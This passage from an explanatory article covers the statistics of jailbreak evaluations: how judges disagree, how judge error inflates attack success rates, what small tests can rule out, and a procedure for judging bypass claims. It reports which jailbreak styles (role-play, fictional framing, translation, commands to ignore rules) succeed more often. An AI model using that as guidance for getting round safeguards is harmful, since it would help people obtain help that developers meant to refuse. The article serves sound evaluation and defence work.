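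He and colleagues chose calls to the target as their measure because every attack needs them and anyone can count them, even when the model is closed. Repeated calls also expose an attacker to rate limits and suspension. But equal calls do not mean equal effort. The method that needed the fewest calls to the target, 3.9 on average, got there by calling its own attacking model many times to polish each prompt. That makes it a good choice for someone who worries about detection and a worse one for someone short of computing power. (The dollar figures of Timm and colleagues measure effort in yet another way.)

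Nguyen and colleagues saw an even larger reversal on Vicuna, another old open-weight model. Under the original rules, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64 percent of 50 requests, and one that sets it in a science-fiction story succeeded on 32 percent. The rewriting attack could draw up to 25 answers per request, from five starting points, while the story attack got one. When both could get up to five answers, the story attack succeeded on 66 percent of requests and the rewriting attack on 16 percent. The new rules also left the rewriting attack with only one starting point, so the number of answers doesn't explain the whole reversal. There was only one run under each set of rules.

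### The same answers under different judges

Nguyen and colleagues also ran an experiment with no jailbreak at all. They sent each of the 50 requests, unchanged, to a small version of Llama 2 a hundred times, at the default randomness of a popular program for running such models. Then they applied three automated judges, and one of the researchers looked through the answers informally:

| Judge | Requests with at least one success in 100 answers |
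|---|---|
| Check for refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model using the StrongREJECT instructions | 50% |
| Informal reading by a person | about 42% |

With only one answer per request, all three automated judges measured an attack success rate of zero for the same model. The published rate for the same model and requests could therefore be 0, 50 or 100 percent, depending only on the number of tries and the judge.

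The 100 percent figure means that every request got at least one answer without a standard refusal phrase. Some of those answers were incoherent text that contained words from the request. The lower figures are more worrying because they suggest that a model that refuses once may well comply if the user keeps asking. But they are uncertain, since nobody had checked that judge's accuracy in this setting and the person reading the answers had no written criteria.

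A refusal check can badly overstate how often an attack succeeds. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages that are scarce in training data, the refusal check counted 96.0 percent of cases across three models as successes, while the StrongREJECT judge counted 2.7 percent. They looked at 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

Which judge is stricter depends on the attack. On the science-fiction attack, the trained classifier found no successes, while the StrongREJECT judge counted 37.3 percent. On translated requests, the classifier reported far more successes than the StrongREJECT judge.

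Some of this disagreement is about what harm means. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Of these, 5 had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the definition to whatever judge they used.

They then applied eight judges from those papers to the same 1,040 answers, half from each of two Llama models under one attack. The success rates for a single model ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent, and two judges disagreed about which model was weaker:

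| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |

Wan and colleagues traced both gaps to particular kinds of answers. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 answers that people had labeled harmful, and 14 of those were misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI's tool flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that people had not labeled harmful, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool processes only the answer, so it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb. Flagging a refusal is plainly an error, but some other cases are matters of opinion. When a model responds to a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, a judge could reasonably call it compliance or harmless parody.

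The cutoff matters as well. One judge rated answers from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6 percent, and counting only 5s gave 1.3 percent. (The human labels came from one person, so they are a reference point and not the truth.)

### Which judges agree best with people?

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six widely used judges on two sets of answers that people had already labelled. The first has 400 answers from four models. The second has 330 answers from one model and is harder because it leaves out refusals. Five of the judges need a general language model, and Mu gave all five the same one so that differences between them would reflect their methods.

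JADES did best on both sets, matching 92.3 and 95.2 percent of the human labels. It breaks a harmful request into smaller questions, scores how far the answer deals with each, and adds up the scores. It wrongly counted 5.8 and 3.9 percent of the unsuccessful answers as successful. StrongREJECT's scoring instructions came second, matching 89.5 and 93.0 percent of the labels. The judge from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, gives a single overall verdict and did considerably worse.

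JADES may have had an advantage on the first set, because its developers also built that set and may have had the same idea of success in mind. But JADES also did best on the second set, which was built by the developers of another judge. Both sets are in English and come from old models, so JADES's low error rates may not carry over to answers from current models.

A plausible overall success rate doesn't prove that a judge is accurate, as the JailbreakBench judge's results on the second set show. Mu's percentages imply that it flagged about 85 of the 330 answers as successes, compared with 73 in the human labels. That would put the success rate at about 26 percent instead of 22. About 30 of the 85 were false alarms, and the judge missed about 18 real successes, so the two kinds of mistake partly cancelled out. They might not cancel at all if another attack produced more of the answers that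 trigger false alarms.

### What judge error does to a rate

In October 2026, the benchmark consortium MLCommons published *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which put 264 harmful requests in 11 categories to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then with jailbreaks. The researchers implemented 12 jailbreaks but left one out of the results because the judges could not handle it. The share of answers judged unsafe rose from 11.08 percent for plain requests to 18.65 percent under attack. Maple, Yucel and colleagues call this 7.57-point difference the resilience gap. An earlier version of the benchmark had reported a gap of 19.8 points, but they warn against reading the fall as progress, since the models, requests, attacks and judges had all changed.

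To measure the judges' accuracy, they compared the verdicts with human labels on 859 answers. The judges missed 16.4 percent of the violations and wrongly flagged 37.9 percent of the acceptable answers. With errors like these, the rate that a study reports is

apparent rate = true rate × (1 − missed) + (1 − true rate) × wrongly flagged

For a model that fails 10 percent of the time, this gives 0.10 × 0.836 + 0.90 × 0.379, or about 42.5 percent. For one that fails 20 percent of the time, it gives about 47.0 percent, and for one that never fails, 37.9 percent. The first two models look far worse than they are, and although the second fails twice as often as the first, its measured rate is less than five points higher.

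Maple and colleagues grade each model by dividing its rate by that of a fixed reference model. This doesn't remove much of the shared error, although they argue that it removes some and that their grades are therefore less affected. If the reference truly failed 10 percent of the time and another model 20 percent, the ratio would be 2 with perfect judges and about 1.1 with these judges. Under the benchmark's rules, that would raise the second model's grade from "Fair" to "Good".

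The measured error rates also can't apply to the benchmark's own answers. Judges that wrongly flag 37.9 percent of acceptable answers could not report an overall rate of 18.65 percent, let alone 11.08. On plain requests about violent crime, they flagged only 3 of 192 answers (1.56 percent), so they can't have wrongly flagged many there. The most likely explanation is that the labelled answers were harder to judge. They all came from jailbreak attempts, which often produce stories, codes or odd formats, and from a partly different set of models.

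If so, the judges' errors probably also differ between the plain and the attacked answers, which makes the resilience gap less reliable. Extra false alarms on oddly formatted answers would widen the gap even if the jailbreaks did nothing. Failing to decode disguised harmful answers would narrow it. Maple and colleagues offer such decoding failures as one explanation for why three models appeared to behave better under attack than without it. They also suggest that the models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand them.

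The same doubt applies to the ranking of the jailbreaks. Role-play and templates drew unsafe answers 35.7 percent of the time, while encodings, small changes to the text and direct commands to ignore the rules drew them 12.0 to 14.9 percent of the time. This ranking agrees with Franco's finding that old disguises rarely work by themselves, and it may well be right. But a judge that confuses fiction with real help would produce a similar pattern.

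The human labels are also limited, because a single person labelled all but the first 40 answers. Nine people labelled those 40 and agreed well on whether each was a violation (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). Maple and colleagues accept that the judges' error is well above their target and advise against treating the rates as precise. They plan a larger set of labels and a new judge for the next version.

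### Correcting for the judge, and when that fails

If a tester knows how often the judge errs, the formula for the apparent rate can be turned round:

true rate = (apparent rate − wrongly flagged) / (1 − missed − wrongly flagged)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade answers, using a sample with human labels to estimate the two error rates. In the example above, an apparent rate of 47.0 percent becomes (0.470 − 0.379) / 0.457, or about 20 percent, which is correct. But applying the same error rates to the benchmark's published 18.65 percent gives a "true" rate of about −42 percent. Because a rate can't be negative, the tester can at least tell that the error rates are wrong for these answers.

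Often the correction fails without such a warning. This happens when the judge's error rates differ between the systems being compared but the tester uses one set of rates for both. Suppose model A truly fails 10 percent of the time and the judge's error rates on it match the measured ones exactly. Model B truly fails 20 percent of the time, but its refusals are easier to recognise, so the judge wrongly flags only 27.9 percent of its acceptable answers.

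| | True rate | Apparent rate | Rate after shared correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 42.5% | 10.0% |
| Model B | 20% | 39.0% | 2.5% |

Model B's true attack success rate is twice Model A's, but it appears lower even before the correction, and afterwards it appears to be only a quarter of A's. The correction divides the difference between the two measured rates by 0.457, which more than doubles any error in that difference.

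*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this reversal. Model judges graded two language models on exam questions whose correct answers were known. The shared correction worked fairly well in mathematics, but in biology it gave a seemingly confident result that the less accurate model was better. The clue was the denominator, Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. In biology, one judge's *J* was 0.382 for the first model's answers and only 0.094 for the second's.

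A comparison can also be unfair when the judge is equally accurate on both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each truly fail 50 percent of the time and the judge correctly classifies 80 percent of each system's answers. The judge's errors are mostly missed violations for the first system and mostly false alarms for the second, so the first appears to fail 46 percent of the time and the second 60 percent. They also cite a jailbreak study that noticed this problem with Claude 2.1, whose way of declining requests led two judges to report harm that wasn't there.

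Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each system before trusting any correction. This makes the correction much less appealing, since people have to label a sample of answers from every system. A tester who has those labels can instead base each system's estimate on them and use the judge's verdicts on the remaining answers only to refine it. In Fiedler's simulations, this method performed much better when the judge was poor. When *J* is very low, however, he advises treating every estimate with more caution instead of looking for a better formula.

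### Judge error over many attempts

Judge error inflates the success rate more when each request is attempted more times, because a request usually counts as a success if the judge flags any one of its answers. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of acceptable answers, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5 percent. Nguyen and colleagues use this calculation to show that an attack that never works could appear to succeed on that share of requests. At the 37.9 percent false-alarm rate that MLCommons measured, the share would reach about 91 percent after five attempts.

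A judge's errors on similar answers are unlikely to be independent, so the real figures would probably be lower. But the effect still favours attacks that rely on many attempts, including the random changes that did so well in He and colleagues' study. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a case in which an attack of that kind had the highest success rate of those compared, but the lowest after the researchers allowed for the judge's false alarms.

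One way to catch false alarms is to keep testing after the first apparent success and collect several flagged answers for each request. If most are false alarms, a person who reads a few should soon notice. Stopping at the first flagged answer saves money but leaves only one answer to check.

### What a published rate has to state

Chouldechova and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues and Wan and colleagues each list what studies should report, and their lists overlap a good deal. Taken together, they ask for the following:

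- what counts as a success, whether that is a missing refusal, a broken policy or usable help, and the cutoff if the judge gives scores
- where the requests came from, how the testers chose them, and why answering them would be harmful
- the exact version of the model, its system prompt and its settings
- how many answers each request could get, when the testers stopped, and whether the percentage counts answers or requests
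- what else the attack used, such as a second language model or knowledge of the target's internal workings
- the result of sending the same requests unchanged, with as many tries as the attack had
- the judge's version and instructions, and whether the attack used the same judge to choose its prompts
- how often the judge misses violations and raises false alarms, measured against human labels for each model and each attack
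- how much the result varies when the testers repeat the whole experiment

The unchanged requests are cheap to test and would have exposed several of the problems described above. The judge's error rates are expensive, because people have to read and label harmful answers from every model. (How far chance alone can move a rate is a separate matter, and depends mainly on the size of the sample.)

Two rates can still be compared when they differ in one of these respects, if that difference is what the study sets out to measure. Zhou and colleagues, for example, changed the wording of a request and kept the models the same. Comparison is harder when several things change at once, as they usually do when the rates come from different papers.

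MLCommons keeps its attack prompts and the make-up of its judges private, because attackers could use the prompts and developers could train models to satisfy the judges without making the models safer. It retains the full records for authorised auditors and researchers. It did publish the judges' error rates, which let outsiders discover that the rates don't fit the benchmark's own results.

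## What can a small test show?

Most people who test an assistant's safeguards make a few dozen attempts at most. Even a test this small can prove that a bypass is possible, because one confirmed success is enough, as it was in each of GAO's four trials. A run of failures can't rule out a bypass, since the next attempt might work, but it does put an upper limit on the likely success rate of similar attempts.

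Chouldechova and colleagues separate descriptive statements, which summarise what happened in a test, from inferential claims, which go beyond it. For example, "None of my 20 prompts worked" is descriptive, but "This assistant's safeguards hardly ever fail" is an inferential claim that 20 prompts may not support.

### What zero successes rule out

The reasoning that Timm and colleagues applied to 1,000 failed attacks works for a test of any size. If *n* independent attempts each have the same chance *p* of success, the 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which the chance that they all fail, (1 − *p*)^*n*, is exactly 5 percent:

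upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Attempts, all failed | 95 percent upper limit |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If the true success rate were above 13.9 percent, 20 attempts in a row would fail less than one time in 20. But 13.9 percent is an upper limit, not an estimate of the rate. All 20 attempts would fail 82 percent of the time if the true rate were 1 percent, and 36 percent of the time if it were 5 percent, so the test can hardly distinguish between assistants with these two rates.

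Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a trial has a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of such trials, recommends a shortcut for samples of more than 30, which is to estimate the limit by dividing 3 by the number of patients. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out that a full formula is more flexible because the user can choose the confidence level. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 in the formula above gives 99 percent confidence and raises the limit for 20 failures to about 21 percent.

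The usual "plus or minus" error bar is useless here because it depends on the variation in the results. Twenty identical failures have no variation, so the margin of error comes out as zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such error bars for any test with fewer than a few hundred data points.

The medical guide also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects in a trial. The equivalent question for a jailbreak test is how many successful bypasses the judge would miss. If the judge misses 24 percent of them, about as many as FAR.AI's graders did, the upper limit on the bypass rate after 20 attempts that all appear to fail rises from 14 to 18 percent.

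### Twenty prompts may be only four ideas

A tester who writes 20 prompts in an afternoon usually has a few ideas and words each one several ways. If an idea fails in one wording, it will probably fail in the next, so the later prompts add less information. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

*m* is the average number of prompts per idea, and *ρ* is the correlation between results for the same idea, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always identical). The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows how quickly the effective sample size shrinks. With 25 prompts per idea and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 290 independent ones.

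For 20 failed prompts made up of four ideas in five wordings each, the approximate limits are:

| Correlation within an idea | Effective sample size | 95 percent upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 14.3 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 36% |
| 1 | 4 | 53% |

The tester can't tell from the results which row applies, because 20 failures look the same whatever the correlation is. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the standard correction for related questions, which treats perfectly correlated questions as a single observation, but it relies on differences between scores, and here there are none. In the simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, only a method that explicitly modeled the groups gave reliable intervals at every sample size. The best remedy for someone running a small test is to try more ideas and fewer wordings of each.

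It also matters whether a rate is per prompt or per answer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* cites an old example, the Claude 2 model card, which reported harmful results on 4 of 328 prompts. If the prompts are independent, the 95 percent interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But users receive answers, and nobody can calculate the rate per answer from the card. On one of those four prompts, about half of the sampled answers were harmful, and the card does not give the total.

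### Stopping, discarding and choosing afterwards

Many testers stop as soon as a bypass works. This is a sensible way to find one, but it gives a poor estimate of how often attempts succeed. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, testers who stop at the first success and divide one by the number of attempts will report a rate of 26 percent on average, because early successes produce very high figures.

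*Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which tests AI agents in several languages over multi-turn conversations, handles this by treating the number of strategies tried before the first success as a waiting time. It uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use for survival times. The estimated share of requests that still hold after *s* attempts is

(1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × … × (1 − *d*ₛ/*n*ₛ)

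where *n* is the number of requests still under test at each attempt and *d* is the number that give way at that attempt. A request that never gives way stays in the calculation for as long as the tester worked on it.

Suppose a tester works on five requests. The assistant complies with three of them, on the second, fifth and eighth attempts. He abandons one of the others after three failures and the last after ten. At each attempt where the assistant complied with a request, we take the fraction of requests still being tested that it refused. Multiplying these fractions gives 4/5 × 2/3 × 1/2, so the assistant would still refuse an estimated 27 percent of requests after eight attempts and would have complied with 73 percent. If the tester discarded the two abandoned requests, he would report that the assistant complies with every request within eight attempts. The 73 percent is very rough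 with only five requests, and it is too high if he abandoned those two because they looked hopeless.

Choosing what to report after seeing the results can mislead just as badly. If a tester sends five prompts in each of ten subjects, and each prompt has an independent 5 percent chance of success, there is about a 20 percent chance that at least one subject shows two or more successes. A tester who reports only that subject will claim a success rate of at least 40 percent and a special weakness that doesn't exist. The tester can check the result by sending new prompts in the same subject and counting only those.

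### Repeating the same prompt

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the level of randomness. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of requests got more than one label. The labels varied most on requests about copyright, where it is often unclear what a model should refuse.

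For one of the models, a single answer matched the verdict from many samples 98.7 percent of the time at the lowest randomness setting and 90.3 percent at the highest. Larsen recommends taking more samples at higher settings, and ten when the settings are mixed. Ten samples may be enough to learn what a model usually does, but they are too few to rule out an occasional bypass. If a model refuses the same request ten times, the upper limit on the bypass rate for that request is still 26 percent.

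Apparent inconsistency can also come from the judge. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) compared counting a jailbreak as successful after one harmful verdict with requiring ten out of ten. The stricter rule lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points on open-weight models. The drop disappeared when the researchers set the judge's randomness to zero, because the judge had been giving different verdicts on the same answer. To find out whether a prompt works reliably, a tester therefore has to collect new answers and grade them all with a judge that always gives the same answer the same verdict.

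### When the assistant changes during a test

Repeated tests are comparable only if the assistant stays the same, and a tester often can't confirm that. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine companies disclose about changes to the models they offer through an API. A company can alter a classifier, a system prompt or the rules that decide which model answers without changing the model's public name. Two of the nine publish a central list of which dated version each general name currently refers to. None of the seven that also run a chatbot discloses the dated version behind it. One DeepSeek API name covered ten documented releases in nineteen months.

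Providers seem to change some models without disclosing it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 models offered through APIs, which found 37 suspected changes in just over four months. Two providers declined to give details when asked, though one said it makes changes regularly. Nearly all the suspected changes affected open-weight models, and the checks could not show whether any change altered a safeguard, so the findings are only weak evidence about the safeguards of the best-known assistants.

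The model can change partway through a conversation. When a safety check sends a request for Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 to a less capable model, as can also happen with Fable 5, that model remains selected for the rest of the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. A tester who misses the notice could therefore attribute every later answer to the wrong model. The checks also read earlier messages, files, search results and the assistant's memory of the user, so a failed attempt can affect the next one. Twenty attempts in one conversation are therefore not independent, even if each prompt uses a new idea.

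### What testers are told to look for

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how much the instructions given to testers change what they find, in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They took five real sets of instructions for human testers, including one from Anthropic and one from the UK's AI Security Institute. They rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. For example, an instruction might name only physical harm at the most general level and one particular poison at the most detailed.

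A language model wrote 100 attacks from each version and refined them against five open-weight models. This produced 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. A judge model decided which attacks had succeeded.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Examples included / not included | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| Definition of harm included / not included | 15.1% / 18.7% |
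| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| General / intermediate / detailed description of the harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

The effect of detail depended on the type of harm. More detail lowered the success rate for physical harm from 14.6 to 12.5 percent. On GLM-5.2, the largest model tested, the rate fell from 13.9 percent to about 5, probably because naming a specific weapon triggers refusals. For psychological harm, the most detailed instructions succeeded most often, at 22.7 percent.

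The results for examples and definitions are weaker than the total of 20,812 attacks would suggest, because those two features varied only between the five original sets of instructions. The comparison is effectively between five cases, and a set with examples could have done better for some other reason. The evidence on subject and detail is stronger because the researchers varied both deliberately. The main patterns also held when a more advanced commercial model wrote the attacks, but human testers might respond to instructions differently from a language model.

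Feffer and colleagues conclude that a testing exercise can't rule out harms that testers weren't told to look for. This applies to informal tests too, since someone who tries and fails to get weapons advice learns almost nothing about how the assistant treats a user who is thinking of suicide.

### A procedure for judging a claim

These checks apply to both reported successes and reported failures. They come in this order because a problem with an early check can make the later ones pointless.

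1. **Version and access.** Find out which model answered, on what date, and whether the tester used an app or an API. Record the settings and any notice that the model had switched.
2. **Request class.** Establish exactly what the tester asked for and which rule says that the assistant should have refused. Getting help with a forged parking permit is no evidence about explosives.
3. **All attempts.** Count every failure, regenerated answer and abandoned conversation. Ask when the tester decided to stop.
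4. **Independent judging.** Give the whole conversation to somebody who has a written definition of success and no stake in the result.
5. **Accuracy.** Have someone qualified check whether the answer is correct. A wrong answer can still show that a safeguard failed, but it may be of no use to an attacker.
6. **Repetition.** Send the same prompts in fresh sessions, with memory off. Fix the number of tries in advance, and leave out the success that prompted the check.
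7. **Transfer.** Try the technique on other requests, chosen before seeing any results. Without this step, a claim should cover only the original request.
8. **Retesting after a repair.** Try both the original prompt and new variations on it, because a developer may have blocked only the exact wording.

Retesting takes more attempts than people tend to expect. If a prompt worked once in ten tries before a repair and never in ten tries afterwards, the repair may have done nothing. A prompt that still works 10 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of failing ten times in a row. A tester needs 299 independent failures in a row to put the upper limit on the success rate below 1 percent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) presents a method for finding changes in a model's behaviour and, whenever the method finds none, states how large a change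 could have gone unnoticed.

### Two invented reports

A hobbyist posts a screenshot of a chatbot app explaining how to forge a parking permit. She says she got the answer after "a few tries" by claiming to need a film prop. The app's rules prohibit help with forgery. The screenshot doesn't show which model answered or what came earlier in the conversation. Nobody else has judged the answer or checked its accuracy, and she hasn't repeated the attempt.

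If the screenshot is genuine and shows usable instructions, we can conclude only that the app gave at least one person help it should have refused, on one request. We can't estimate a success rate from the post. We also can't tell whether the film-prop story made the difference, because she never tried asking without it. If she sent the same prompt in ten fresh sessions and it worked in six, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate would be about 26 to 88 percent. That estimate would be imprecise, but the six successes would show that the prompt works repeatedly on this request.

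A second tester sees her post and sends 20 prompts about forged permits to the same company's model through its API, each in a new session. He tries four ideas of his own, each worded five ways. All 20 fail, and he announces that the bypass is fake or that the company has fixed it.

His results don't support either claim, because he tested a different route to the model and never used her prompt. If he recorded the version and judged the answers correctly, and if the results are independent, he can conclude at most that prompts like his, sent through the API to that version, probably succeed less than 14 percent of the time. If the five wordings of each idea always succeed or fail together, that limit rises to 53 percent.

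To test her claim, he would have to send her prompt to the app many times. If the prompt works on 5 percent of attempts, he would need 59 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it work at least once.
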